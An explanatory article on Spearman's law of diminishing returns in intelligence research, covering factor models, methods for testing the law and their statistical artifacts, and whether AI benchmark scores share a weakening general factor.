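# Spearman's law of diminishing returns and whether general capability weakens as a common factor in stronger AI models

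## Background: how correlated test scores yield a general factor

Spearman's law of diminishing returns is the claim that general ability links skills less strongly in more able people, so that scores on different mental tests correlate weakly in groups of high ability and strongly in groups of low ability. The English psychologist Charles Spearman argued this in 1927, according to the summary in Fogarty and Stankov's *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"* (1995). AI models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, which raises the question of whether these correlations weaken as models get better.

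### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group of test takers. At 1, a person's score on the first test determines their score on the second, while at 0 it doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of the second. The square of the correlation is the share of variance (the spread of scores around their average) in one test that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 means that each test accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other.

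In 1904 Spearman published the correlations among six measures of schoolchildren: classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination (the ability to tell musical pitches apart). All fifteen pairs correlated positively. The highest correlation was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between music and pitch discrimination. Pitch discrimination correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with music, which is odd if abilities are separate talents.

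Scores on different tests all correlate positively across a population, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. It is so regular that some have named it the "First Law of Intelligence", though Fogarty and Stankov think it is interesting only at the top of the ability range. Positive correlations at the bottom are close to a necessity, because every ability suffers if a brain is hardly functioning, but no comparable limit applies at the top. The pattern also has exceptions. *g versus c* cites an archive of hundreds of correlation matrices from intelligence tests, where some correlations among individual items are low, zero or even negative.

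### How much of the variance one dimension can hold

Fifteen correlations are hard to take in at once, and most batteries produce more. The first principal component summarizes them as a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to spread the test takers out as widely as possible. The first-component share is the percentage of total score variance that this sum captures.

The arithmetic is simple when every pair of tests correlates equally. Take k tests, rescale each to a variance of 1, and let every pair correlate at r, where r is positive. No test differs from any other, so the first component gives them all the same weight, 1/√k (by convention the squared weights add up to 1). The variance of the weighted sum then contains k terms from the tests themselves and k(k − 1) terms from their correlations, all divided by k:

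variance of the first component = (k + k(k − 1)r)/k = 1 + (k − 1)r

The total variance of the battery is k, so

first-component share = (1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If every pair of five tests correlates at 0.2, the first principal component explains (1 + 0.8)/5, or 36%, of the total variance. The share rises to 60% at a correlation of 0.5 and 84% at 0.8. For a fixed number of tests, the share falls exactly when the correlation falls.

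The first component's share can mislead because it depends on the number of tests as well as on their correlations. Under the formula, five uncorrelated tests still have a first-component share of 20%, because each of the five components explains an equal share of the variance. At r = 0.5, the first component's share is 60% for five tests and 54% for twelve. A difference in share between two batteries of different length may therefore partly reflect the number of tests.

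### Common factors, g loadings and specific variance

The reason for that floor is that a principal component soaks up all kinds of variance, including what belongs to one test alone. A common factor is meant to capture only what the tests share. In the simplest version each standardised score has two parts:

score on test j = λⱼ × g + remainder

Here g is the general factor, the single dimension that best accounts for the correlations among the tests. The multiplier λⱼ is the test's g loading, which equals the test's correlation with g. For example, repeating a string of digits backwards has a higher g loading than repeating it forwards. The remainder produces specific variance, the variation that g does not account for. This variance comes partly from skill specific to the test and partly from measurement error.

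If g is the only thing two tests share, their correlation must equal the product of their loadings, and Spearman's school data come fairly close to this. Classics has a loading of 0.96 and French 0.88, so their predicted correlation is about 0.84, and the observed correlation is 0.83. For music (0.65) and pitch (0.67), the predicted correlation is about 0.44 and the observed one is 0.40. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance associated with g. This share is about 92% for classics and 42% for music, so more than half of the variance in the children's music scores was specific to music.

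Factor analysis and principal component analysis attribute different shares of the variance to the leading dimension of the same data. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, each test has a loading of √r on the general factor, which accounts for r of the total variance. The first principal component accounts for r + (1 − r)/k.

| Correlation of every pair | g loading of each test | Variance due to g | First-component share, 5 tests | First-component share, 12 tests |
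|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 20% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 80% | 84% | 82% |

The gap is widest for short batteries with weak correlations. This is a problem because the law predicts weak correlations at high ability levels. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human intelligence test scores.

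### Higher-order and bifactor structures

A model with one general factor and a leftover part for each test is too simple for most real batteries. Vocabulary and general knowledge correlate more closely with each other than either does with a puzzle about shapes, and one general factor cannot explain the extra correlation. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wechsler adult test as its example. The test has fifteen subtests under four broad abilities: verbal ability, perceptual organisation, working memory and processing speed. Researchers usually add g to this kind of structure in one of two ways.

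In a higher-order model, g affects subtest scores only through the broad abilities. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) gives the example of spelling, where g affects a broad ability based on learned knowledge, which in turn affects the spelling score. Suppose a vocabulary subtest loads 0.8 on verbal ability and verbal ability loads 0.9 on g. The subtest's loading on g is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Its variance is 52% general, 12% verbal but not general, and 36% unique to the subtest. A subtest that loads only 0.6 on verbal ability would have less general and less verbal variance, but in the same ratio, because the higher-order model imposes that ratio on every verbal subtest.

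A bifactor model drops the restriction. Each subtest loads directly on g and also on a narrower factor, and the narrower factors are independent of g and of each other. A subtest can therefore load heavily on the verbal factor and only weakly on g, or the reverse.

Cucina and Byle compared the bifactor and higher-order models in 58 datasets covering 1.7 million people, and the bifactor model fit better in more than 90% of 166 comparisons. This overstates the evidence for the bifactor model, because the higher-order model is a special case of it and a more flexible model can fit any data more easily. In simulations that Cucina and Byle review, researchers generated scores from a higher-order model, yet the bifactor model still had better fit statistics 64–83% of the time. Cucina and Byle argue that this bias is too small to explain a rate above 90%.

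Kan and colleagues offer a third possibility, a network in which abilities directly influence one another with no general cause. They simulated data from this network and from each of the other structures. They found the network a plausible source of the patterns seen in real data, and they rejected the bifactor model as the true one. On the network account, g is still a useful summary of abilities, just as a person's general health sums up their symptoms without causing any of them.

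So a general factor in the data does not show whether a general ability exists in the mind. Much of what follows does not depend on the answer, because the law can be true of g as a statistical summary, whatever causes it.

### AI models as test takers

The same mathematics works for AI models. Researchers put the models in the rows of a table and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in the columns, then correlate the columns. Zhu (2026) did this in *One Capability or Many?* using a public leaderboard as of July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Each configuration is one model at one reasoning-effort setting. The benchmarks use different units, so Zhu rescaled each one to the same mean and spread before extracting factors.

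All pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. For twelve tests, the formula above then predicts that the first component will account for 81% of the variance, and Zhu found 79.4%. The observed share is slightly lower because the average comes from correlations of ranks and the component from correlations of raw scores. When both come from the same correlations, the formula gives the minimum share, and unequal correlations can only raise it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a share of 64% for four benchmarks with a mean correlation of 0.43, where the formula gives 57%, though its data cover only four models. High shares are common in AI data. For instance, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks to one factor.

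Loadings carry over in the same way. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covers twelve benchmarks of how well models understand physical scenes. Their loadings on the first component run from 0.48 for RealWorldQA to 0.88 for CV-Bench, so the general dimension accounts for about 23% of the variance in the first and 77% in the second. Two tests that both depend on a general factor should correlate somewhat, unless something specific to them offsets its effect. In the audit, VSI-Bench (spatial reasoning in video) and BLINK (perception across several images) have a raw correlation of practically zero. Once the analysts removed general capability, estimated from nine other benchmarks, the correlation was −0.36. Among models of equal general capability, those stronger on one tended to be weaker on the other.

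*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fitted higher-order and bifactor structures to results from more than 4,000 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The researchers prefer the bifactor structure, which has a general factor that tracks model size and a specific factor for each of six benchmarks, but its advantage over the higher-order structure was slight. Flexible statistical models also still fit well when the researchers randomly shuffled questions among the benchmarks, so a specific factor named after a benchmark need not correspond to a distinct skill.

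The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a population. Psychologists can try to sample people at random, but nobody samples AI models that way. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so a table that spans several years mixes early models that are bad at everything with late models that are good at everything, which alone produces high correlations. Models also train on overlapping text from the internet, and companies tune them towards known benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that a "population" of language models is a sound notion. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the field changes too fast for stable factors, and size, which is a design choice and not an ability, drives scores on most tasks. Many leaderboard entries are also variants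 of a few base models, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of entries.

### What a factor cannot say about one test taker

A factor describes differences across a population. A share of 60% means that the general factor accounts for 60% of the differences among the people tested, not that 60% of any person's mind is general. One model's scores on twelve benchmarks form a single row of the table, and calculating correlations between benchmarks requires more than one row.

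Testing one person many times can produce a different pattern of correlations from testing many people once. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults each perform nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 days. They examined whether each participant's good days on one task were also good days on the others. The general factor was much weaker within individuals than between them. On an index that reaches 3 when all nine tasks weigh equally on the first component, differences between people gave 2.93. Daily variation within a person gave 2.08, or 1.06 after the researchers removed practice effects. The pattern also varied considerably between participants.

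A single test taker can be placed on the factor only relative to everyone else in the sample. Krakauer placed nineteen models on a scale from 0 to 100, with the weakest, Llama 2 70B Chat, at 0 and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, at 100. Adding a better model would lower o1-preview's score even though its abilities hadn't changed.

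## What the law of diminishing returns claims

### Spearman's comparison of two groups of children

In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman's main evidence for the law was a comparison of two groups of children who took the same twelve tests. He took the scores from Abelson, an earlier researcher who had tested 78 ordinary schoolchildren and 22 children then labelled "mentally defective", who would now be in special education. The tests ranged from finding opposites and spotting absurdities to tapping and grip strength.

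After correction for measurement error, which raises correlations to the level that perfectly reliable tests would show, the average correlation between tests was 0.47 among the ordinary children and 0.78 in the special-education group. For twelve tests, these averages imply that the first principal component accounts for at least 51% of the variance among the ordinary children and 80% in the other group. The difference was far larger for some pairs of tests, such as interpreting pictures and judging lengths, which correlated at 0.80 in the special-education group and 0.06 among the ordinary children. With only 22 children, though, any single correlation is very uncertain.

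Spearman added comparisons by age and education. The psychologist Cyril Burt had correlated children's scores on a reasoning test with their teachers' estimates of them, and the correlation was 0.78 at ages 10–11 but 0.59 at ages 13–14. Tests also correlated less with g among university students than similar tests did among schoolchildren. The correlation for a completion test was 0.53 among university students and 0.88 among schoolchildren, and for memory for digits it was 0.22 and 0.41.

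In each case the correlations were lower in the group with more g. Spearman thought of g as a mental energy that drives a separate engine for each specific ability, and inferred that extra energy helps less when a person already has plenty. He compared this to a ship that makes 15 knots on a moderate amount of coal. Some extra coal adds another five knots, but twice as much extra coal adds much less than ten. Economists call the same pattern in farming the law of diminishing returns, because after a certain point each further amount of capital spent on a piece of land adds less to its yield.

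Spearman proposed the law tentatively. The university had already turned away weaker applicants, and such selection lowers correlations by itself, a problem now called range restriction. He also expected people to differ more in their specific abilities with age. He left open whether these complications explained the whole pattern and wrote only that a genuine law "possibly" exists. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, call this a halting suggestion and think he might have been surprised at what later researchers built on it.

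### The revival in 1989

Psychologists seem to have largely forgotten the claim until Detterman and Daniel rediscovered it in 1989. According to Arden and Plomin, the 1989 study included children of high-school age and found that the general factor was up to twice as strong in the low-ability group as in the high-ability group. That result prompted most of the later research.

The law also changed how some people thought about g. According to Fogarty and Stankov, Detterman argued that on Spearman's account g represents stupidity, because it matters most among people who have the least of it. Detterman proposed instead that each person has a set of independent abilities, and that g arises because a single test draws on several of them at once.

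*On the Problem of Spurious Non-Linear Effects in Aggregated Scores* (Molenaar, 2018) places Detterman and Daniel's work in a "first wave" of studies that compare separate groups of people. Studies in the second wave test a slightly different claim, because they keep everyone in one sample and estimate how the effect of g changes along the scale.

### Several claims under one name

In the oldest version of the law, tests should correlate less on average in more able groups. In a related version, the first component should account for a smaller share of the variance in those groups. Arden and Plomin tested the second version by dividing British twins into low and high groups by their scores on one test and calculating the share from three others. At age 7, in one of their two samples, the share was 45.9% in the low group and 42.3% in the high group. If all three pairs of tests correlated equally,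 these shares would correspond to correlations of only about 0.19 and 0.13. The two versions can give different results because the share also depends on how equal the correlations are.

Both versions need a dividing line between low and high ability, and where to draw it is somewhat arbitrary. In a third version, no line is needed because g loadings fall continuously as g rises, so the tests depend on g a little less at each higher level.

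The fourth version, described in *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?*, is that the variance in scores that g doesn't explain is larger among people with high g. This could happen even if g affected everyone's scores equally.

Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, list three modern criteria for the law: curved loadings, growing specific variance, and a distribution of g with a longer tail at the low end than at the high end. The third is a less direct sign, because it describes how many people have each level of g, not how g affects their scores at that level.

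*Modeling differentiation of cognitive abilities within the higher-order factor model* (2010) distinguishes five ways in which correlations in a higher-order model could differ between ability levels, and only one of them is a changing role for g. For example, if vocabulary scores track g less closely among more able people, the reason could be a weaker link between g and verbal ability or between verbal ability and the vocabulary test.

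### A model with diminishing returns built in

In the basic factor model, a test has the same g loading for everyone. A quadratic model lets the effect of g change with its level:

score = a × g + b × g² + specific part

The slope of this curve at a given level of g is a + 2b × g. It measures how a small increase in g affects the score of someone at that level, so it replaces the g loading. If b is negative, the slope falls as g rises.

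Suppose that a is 0.8, b is −0.1 and the specific variance is 0.36 at every level, with g measured in standard deviations from the average. Moving from g = 0 to g = 1 raises the expected score by 0.7. The next step adds 0.5 and the one after that 0.3, just as each extra load of coal adds less to the speed of Spearman's ship.

The correlations follow from the slope. Take three groups of people centred on g = −2, 0 and +2, and let g vary equally within each group, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance that g produces in a group is then roughly the square of the slope at its centre:

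- At g = −2 the slope is 1.2, so g produces a variance of 1.44 out of a total of 1.80, or 80%.
- At g = 0 the slope is 0.8, and g produces 0.64 out of 1.00, or 64%.
- At g = +2 the slope is 0.4, and g produces 0.16 out of 0.52, or 31%.

Two tests that follow this curve and share nothing except g would therefore correlate at about 0.80 in the low group, 0.64 in the middle group and 0.31 in the high group. Treating the curve as straight within each group understates the shares by less than three percentage points. The model can't hold above g = 4, where the slope reaches zero and any further g would lower the score, but only about one person in 30,000 is that far above average.

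These numbers are close to some real estimates. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, fitted a model with a quadratic term to the scores of 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. For fifth-grade mathematics, they estimated that a was 0.84 and b was −0.12. Across all tests and ages, 26 of their 34 estimates of b were negative, six did not differ reliably from zero and two were positive.

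The size of b also depends on the test, so the law may hold strongly for one test and hardly at all for another in the same battery. Molenaar estimated b for 14 subtests of an intelligence test given to 1,112 Hungarians aged 16 to 90. All 14 estimates were negative, but they ranged from −0.23 for copying patterns with blocks to practically zero for general knowledge.

Fogarty and Stankov think that difficulty is part of the reason, and explain this with an analogy to lifting weights. A little extra strength helps a weak person lift a moderate weight but makes no difference to a strong person, who could lift it anyway. With a very heavy weight, the extra strength helps only the strong person, because the weak person still can't move it. In the quadratic model, a test hard enough to work like the very heavy weight would have a positive b, and its correlations with similar tests would rise with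 ability. This may explain the two positive estimates from Bardach and colleagues, which are for reading and repeating digits backwards at the start of kindergarten. Both tasks are hard for most five-year-olds.

### Falling loadings or growing specific variance

In the example above, g accounts for a smaller share of the variance at high ability because the slope on g is smaller there, while the specific variance stays at 0.36. The share would also fall if the slope stayed constant and the specific variance rose. With a slope of 0.8 for everyone and a specific variance of 0.16 at g = −2, 0.36 at g = 0 and 1.44 at g = +2, the shares are the same as in the example.

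| Level of g | Share due to g | Falling loadings: slope | Falling loadings: specific standard deviation | Growing specific variance: slope | Growing specific variance: specific standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 80% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 64% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| +2 | 31% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Correlations between tests can be lower among able people either because loadings fall or because specific variance grows, and a table of correlations can't show which. If loadings fall and all tests follow the same curve, able people's scores on any two tests differ by as much as other people's do. The correlation is lower only because g separates able people less from one another. If specific variance grows, able people's skills spread further from their general level, and the typical gap between two of a person's scores is three times as large at g = +2 as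 at g = −2.

A fall in g's share of the variance therefore does not by itself show that able people have more lopsided talents, because loadings can fall without specific variance growing. Bardach and colleagues also estimated whether a specific ability, such as a knack for science, matters more or less as g rises. On the fifth-grade science test, both the loading on g and the effect of specific ability fell as g rose. Their estimates imply that one standard deviation of specific ability was worth about 0.72 standardised points at g = −2, but only 0.08 at g = +2. They interpret this kind of result as some evidence that a specific skill can make up for low general ability.

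A further difficulty is that the two mechanisms are nearly the same thing on different scales. Suppose the top of the scoring scale is squeezed to half its length in the world where specific variance grows. The able group's slope drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and its specific standard deviation from 1.2 to 0.6, matching the able group in the world where loadings fall. The share due to g hardly changes, because squeezing the scale shrinks both parts of the score alike. Saying that specific variance has grown therefore requires assuming that a point at the top of the scale represents as much skill as a point at the bottom. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) complain in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* that many studies use methods that need this assumption but offer no serious argument for it.

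### Differences with age

Age differentiation is the claim that the general factor changes in strength as people grow older. Spearman did not separate this claim from the law of diminishing returns, since he used older children and adults as examples of people with more g. Children gain ability as they grow, so comparing different ages mixes the two effects. To test the law alone, researchers have to compare people of the same age.

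The first-component share can even rise with age while falling with ability. Among the British twins, the share for all children together rose from 48% at age 7 to 54% at age 10. At both ages it was lower in the abler group, though the difference was statistically significant only at age 7. If older children behaved like abler ones, the share should have fallen with age.

Bardach and colleagues explain that theories of development make opposite predictions about how correlations between skills change with age. According to investment theory, children put their general ability into particular subjects, depending on their interests and schooling, so the correlations should fall. Under mutualism they should rise, because skills help one another grow. Bardach and colleagues found little change in g loadings between kindergarten and fifth grade, but specific abilities came to matter more. The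 loading of mathematics on a specific mathematical ability rose from about zero at the start of kindergarten to 0.41 in fourth grade, while its g loading fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review, likewise treats differentiation by ability and by age as separate hypotheses, and finds support for ability differentiation in children but none for age differentiation.

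### Diminishing returns in AI training

Spearman's law is about how scores on different tests vary together across a population. When people who build AI models talk about diminishing returns, they usually mean instead that each further increase in the computing power used for training improves a model by less.

Spearman's law and diminishing returns to computing power do not imply each other. If each doubling of computing power adds fewer points than the one before, but the same number on every benchmark, returns diminish while the benchmarks remain perfectly correlated. If returns hold steady but developers start to specialise, one in mathematics and another in conversation, correlations could fall without any slowdown in progress.

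### Uneven profiles

Everyone's profile of abilities is uneven to some degree, and the law is not needed to explain why. Spearman argued that many abilities barely depend on g and vary almost independently of each other. With enough such abilities, anyone will be far above average at a few and far below average at a few others. He concluded that every normal person is a genius at something and an idiot at something, though it may take some searching to find out what. This argument applies equally to people with little g, so the law must mean more than that able people have uneven profiles.

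Sorjonen and colleagues measured unevenness directly, as the spread of each person's scores across tests. Among 225 Brazilian high-school students who took 17 tests, those with higher average scores tended to have more even scores (a correlation of −0.42). This may be due more to the tests than to the students. They suspect that ceiling effects contribute to such patterns, because a student who gets nearly everything right on every test can't have very uneven scores.

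A harder case is a group whose members are all uneven in the same way. Suppose three people score 90, 80 and 70 on a vocabulary test and 50, 40 and 30, in the same order, on shape puzzles. Each scores 40 points higher on vocabulary, yet the two tests correlate at exactly 1, the first-component share is 100% and there is no specific variance. Correlations don't depend on the average score on each test, so a strength that everyone shares doesn't affect them.

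If an able group looked like this and a less able group had flat profiles, the able group would have the more skewed profiles, but its correlations would still be as high as possible. Falling loadings can even produce a shared skew, if they fall faster on some tests than on others. Suppose vocabulary has a constant slope of 0.8 while shape puzzles follow the quadratic curve above. Everyone at g = +2 then has an expected score of 1.6 on vocabulary and 1.2 on puzzles. To find this kind of skew, researchers have to compare the group's average on each test with an outside standard, such as the scores of the general population.

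## How the law is tested and how a test can mislead

### Splitting a sample by ability

Most studies of the law split a sample into a more able and a less able group and look for lower correlations or a lower first-component share in the more able group. Arden and Plomin split the British twins this way.

*Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) describes an example with eight aptitude tests and 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. When the researchers split the children by verbal reasoning, the first-component share of the other seven tests was 36.2% among high scorers and 43.6% among low scorers. A split by numerical ability gave 40.9% and 46.2%, and a split by spatial ability gave 46.2% and 52.9%. The high scorers had the lower share each time, as the law predicts. But changing the splitting test moved the shares by up to ten percentage points, more than the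 gap between high and low scorers in any split.

Choosing where to split the sample is also a problem. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) reviews a related claim, that creativity and intelligence correlate only below a certain level of intelligence. Weiss and colleagues found almost as many proposed levels as studies, and they warn that researchers can try different cuts until one gives the result they want. People close to the cut may also be put in the wrong group. Tests also measure people of very low or very high ability less precisely, because few items suit them, and this lowers correlations at both extremes.

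### Range restriction

Splitting a sample by ability lowers correlations even if the law is false, because people within each group differ less in g than people in the whole sample. If g is normally distributed, its variance within the upper or lower half is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, of its variance in the whole population.

Take a test with a g loading of 0.8 for everyone. In the whole population g produces 0.64 of the test's variance and specific sources produce the other 0.36. In either half, g produces only 0.64 × 0.36, or about 0.23, while the specific variance is still 0.36. The share due to g therefore drops from 64% to 0.23/(0.23 + 0.36), or 39%. The same arithmetic works for other cuts:

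| Group | Variance of g | Share of test variance due to g |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 64% |
| Less able half | 0.36 | 39% |
| More able half | 0.36 | 39% |
| Bottom 90% | 0.71 | 56% |
| Top 10% | 0.17 | 23% |

Two such tests would correlate at 0.64 in the whole sample and 0.39 in each half. Comparing the halves with each other is fair, but comparing the more able half with the whole sample would show a large drop unrelated to the law. Splitting the sample unequally is worse. In the table, the top tenth and everyone else differ by 33 percentage points even though the loading never changes. The real gaps among the Irish children were five to seven points.

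These figures assume that researchers can split people by g itself. If they split by another test with a g loading of 0.8, each half keeps about 59% of the variance of g, and the share due to g is 51% in both halves. Splitting by a better measure of g therefore lowers the share in both halves. This may partly explain why the Irish figures depend so much on the splitting test.

### Factor models for separate groups

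In multi-group factor analysis, researchers fit the same factor model to all ability groups at once and check which parts of it differ. Lower g loadings, less variance in g, or more test-specific variance in the abler group can all count as support for the law. The method assumes that the same factors describe both groups, and it still requires a cutoff to separate them.

Unlike a comparison of correlations, this method can separate the slope of scores on g from the variance of g. In the example above, the slope is 0.8 in both halves and only the variance of g is smaller. But if every loading in the able group were half as large, the tests would vary together exactly as if the loadings were unchanged and g had a quarter of its variance. A fall in all loadings by the same proportion can therefore look like range restriction.

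Narrower ability groups would show more detail, but each group has to be large. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling nonlinear moderation effects with local structural equation modelling (LSEM)*, note that many researchers treat 200 people as the minimum for a model of this kind, so ten groups would require at least 2,000.

### Loadings that change along a scale

Nonlinear factor analysis avoids the cut by fitting the quadratic model described earlier to the whole sample. A negative coefficient on the squared term counts as support for the law.

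This method needs a lot of people because the bend in the curve is slight. Bardach and colleagues quote an estimate that researchers need about 1,450 people for a better than 80% chance of detecting ability differentiation with it, compared with 250 for age differentiation. Their own sample is easily large enough, but Spearman's 100 children would have been far too few. A weaker effect or less reliable tests would require more people.

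Moderated factor analysis, a more general method, lets loadings and specific variance rise or fall with another variable, the moderator, which can be age or an estimate of g. Loadings that fall and specific variance that grows as the estimate of g rises count as support for the law. Molenaar includes age in the same model as g, so that a change with age isn't mistaken for a change with ability.

Both methods require researchers to choose the shape of the change in advance. Liu and colleagues object that the usual choices, such as a straight line or a quadratic curve, are unbounded, whereas many psychological changes level off at both ends. Both methods also assume that equal steps in test scores represent equal steps in ability.

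The signs of the law can conflict. *Modeling ability differentiation in the second-order factor model* (2011) tests the three modern criteria together on Spanish data, which Sorjonen and Melin describe as the scores of 588 young adults on 14 subtests. It found some evidence of curved loadings and of a g distribution with a longer tail at the low end, as the law predicts, but specific variance tended to fall as g rose, contrary to the law.

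### Local structural equation models

With local structural equation models, researchers refit the factor model at a series of points along the moderator, so they don't have to choose a cut or a curve in advance. Few people have exactly the chosen level of ability, so each fit uses data from everyone. As *Estimating Local Structural Equation Models* explains, a person's weight in the fit is 1 at the chosen point and shrinks with distance from it. Loadings that fall as ability rises would support the law.

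A very wide weighting hides any change because every point has nearly the same sample, while a very narrow one makes the estimates follow chance variation.

Range restriction is severe in these models, but it can be equal at every point. If ability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of h, the variance of ability in the weighted sample is h²/(1 + h²). With h = 0.5 it is 0.2 at every point, so loadings at different points are comparable. The average ability in the weighted sample can differ from the point, though. For a point at +2 it is 1.6, because more people are just below +2 than just above it. If ability has a skewed distribution, the variance also differs between points.

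The result can depend on the method. In Weiss and colleagues' review, studies that split the sample mostly found a level of intelligence above which creativity and intelligence were less strongly correlated, while studies that used multi-group factor analysis did not. Weiss and colleagues then applied local models and two other methods to samples of 456 and 438 people, and found no such level with any of the three methods.

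### Skewed scores

A distribution is skewed if one tail is longer than the other. Scores have positive skew when a few people score far above the rest, and negative skew when a few score far below.

In *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013) showed that skewed scores can make the law appear to hold in studies that split the sample. In their simulations, positive skew produced the pattern the law predicts and negative skew produced the reverse, even though the skew was mild enough that most researchers would have ignored it. They found broadly the same effects in real test scores from twins who had grown up apart. Since most of the evidence for it came from studies that split the sample, they concluded that the law's empirical support was in doubt.

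The likely mechanism is a change in specific variance. Sorjonen and Melin report that specific variance grew with g in Murray and colleagues' positively skewed test batteries, which would lower correlations in the more able half.

### Ceilings and easy items

Tests that are too easy can falsely appear to show the law in another way. Suppose a person's chance p of getting an item right rises with g along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. A small gain in g then raises the expected score in proportion to p(1 − p), so the variance that g produces is proportional to the square of p(1 − p). The variance due to luck on individual items is proportional to p(1 − p), so the ratio of g variance to luck variance is also proportional to p(1 − p).

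This quantity is 0.25 for people who get half the items right and 0.0475 for people who get 95% right. So near the ceiling, g matters about a fifth as much relative to luck as it does in the middle, and the test correlates less with other tests. A very hard test has the same effect on people at the bottom.

Fogarty and Stankov tested this idea on 25 boys of high ability and 20 of low ability. In one task, the boys heard or saw a set of letters twice and had to spot which letter had changed. The high-ability boys averaged 88% correct, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. When they had to do a musical task at the same time, their average fell to 58% and the standard deviation rose to 21 points, so the harder version separated them better. The whole battery included several of these double tasks, and its tests shared more variance in the high-ability group, the opposite of what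 the law predicts. In a second study, which used tests of perceptual speed that were easy for everyone, the correlations were the same in both groups. The groups are too small for either result to be firm, but the first is consistent with ceilings explaining part of the law.

Scores that bunch under a ceiling usually have negative skew, and negative skew produced the reverse of the law in Murray and colleagues' simulations. These results are compatible because skew can have several causes, and each affects loadings and specific variance differently.

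### One true effect and two imitations

Korneev and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart with moderated factor analysis. They used the scores of 11,335 military school recruits on tests of analogies, syllogisms, memory for shapes and verbal memory. They also simulated three sets of scores with similar correlations, but only one set contained a true effect.

In the set with the true effect, loadings fell and leftover variance (what neither g nor narrower abilities explain) grew as g rose. For the second set, they stretched the bottom of the scale and squeezed the top, which is roughly what happens when a test has more easy items than hard ones. For the third, they simulated 17,000 people and removed the highest scorers, leaving 12,218. They then estimated how loadings and leftover variance changed with each extra standard deviation of general ability:

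| Data | Change in loadings | Change in leftover variance |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.03 to −0.02 | +0.03 to +0.04 |
| Too many easy items | −0.05 to −0.02 | −0.11 to −0.10 |
| Highest scorers removed | −0.09 to −0.06 | −0.05 to −0.02 |
| Highest scorers removed, scores normalised | −0.06 to −0.05 | +0.04 to +0.05 |
| Recruits | −0.07 to −0.04 | −0.19 to −0.07 |

Loadings seemed to fall in every set, and they fell most in a set with no true effect. Researchers often normalise skewed scores, which means reshaping them into a bell curve. Before normalisation, leftover variance grows only in the set with the true effect, so it can distinguish that set from the others. But when Korneev and colleagues normalised the sample without its highest scorers, it showed the same pattern as the true effect, but stronger. They suspect that no analysis of ordinary total scores can tell the two apart.

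The recruits' results looked more like those from the set with too many easy items. Only 15% of the tasks had a solve rate below 40% among the recruits, which could mean that the tests were easy or that the recruits were able. Korneev and colleagues suggest that too many easy items could also explain the falling specific variance in the Spanish data.

The scoring method also mattered. With total scores, loadings fell most for verbal memory and least for syllogisms. After Korneev and colleagues removed 164 suspected guessers and rescored the tests with a method that accounts for each item's difficulty, loadings fell most for syllogisms and least for verbal memory. A larger sample would not settle which scoring method is right, because it makes small artifacts as easy to detect as small true effects.

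### Replies based on single items

Researchers can address the scaling problem by analysing answers to individual items instead of total scores. Molenaar simulated tests with no ability differentiation. Analysing total scores wrongly found an effect 3–9% of the time when equal steps in the total score matched equal steps in ability, close to the 5% that researchers normally accept, but 88–94% of the time when they did not match. A model of individual items reduced the error rate to 2–6% and still detected a true effect in 70–81% of simulations that had one.

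*Differentiation of cognitive abilities in the WAIS-IV at the item level* (2017) applies this approach to the Hungarian data described earlier and finds consistent ability differentiation across the items. The systematic review *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* included only methodologically sound studies, and most of their results still supported the law. Uneven scales therefore can't easily explain all of the evidence.

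Molenaar lists a non-normal distribution of ability as an open issue for the item model, and Korneev and colleagues created such a distribution by removing the highest scorers. The model also analyses each subtest separately, so it can't show whether a loading changes with g or with a narrower ability.

### Illness, low motivation and other disturbances

Even a perfect scale can't help if some people don't show what they can do. Someone who is ill, bored or struggling with the language of the test will do badly on everything. These people end up in the low-scoring group, and the differences between them and the rest of that group raise the correlations between all tests.

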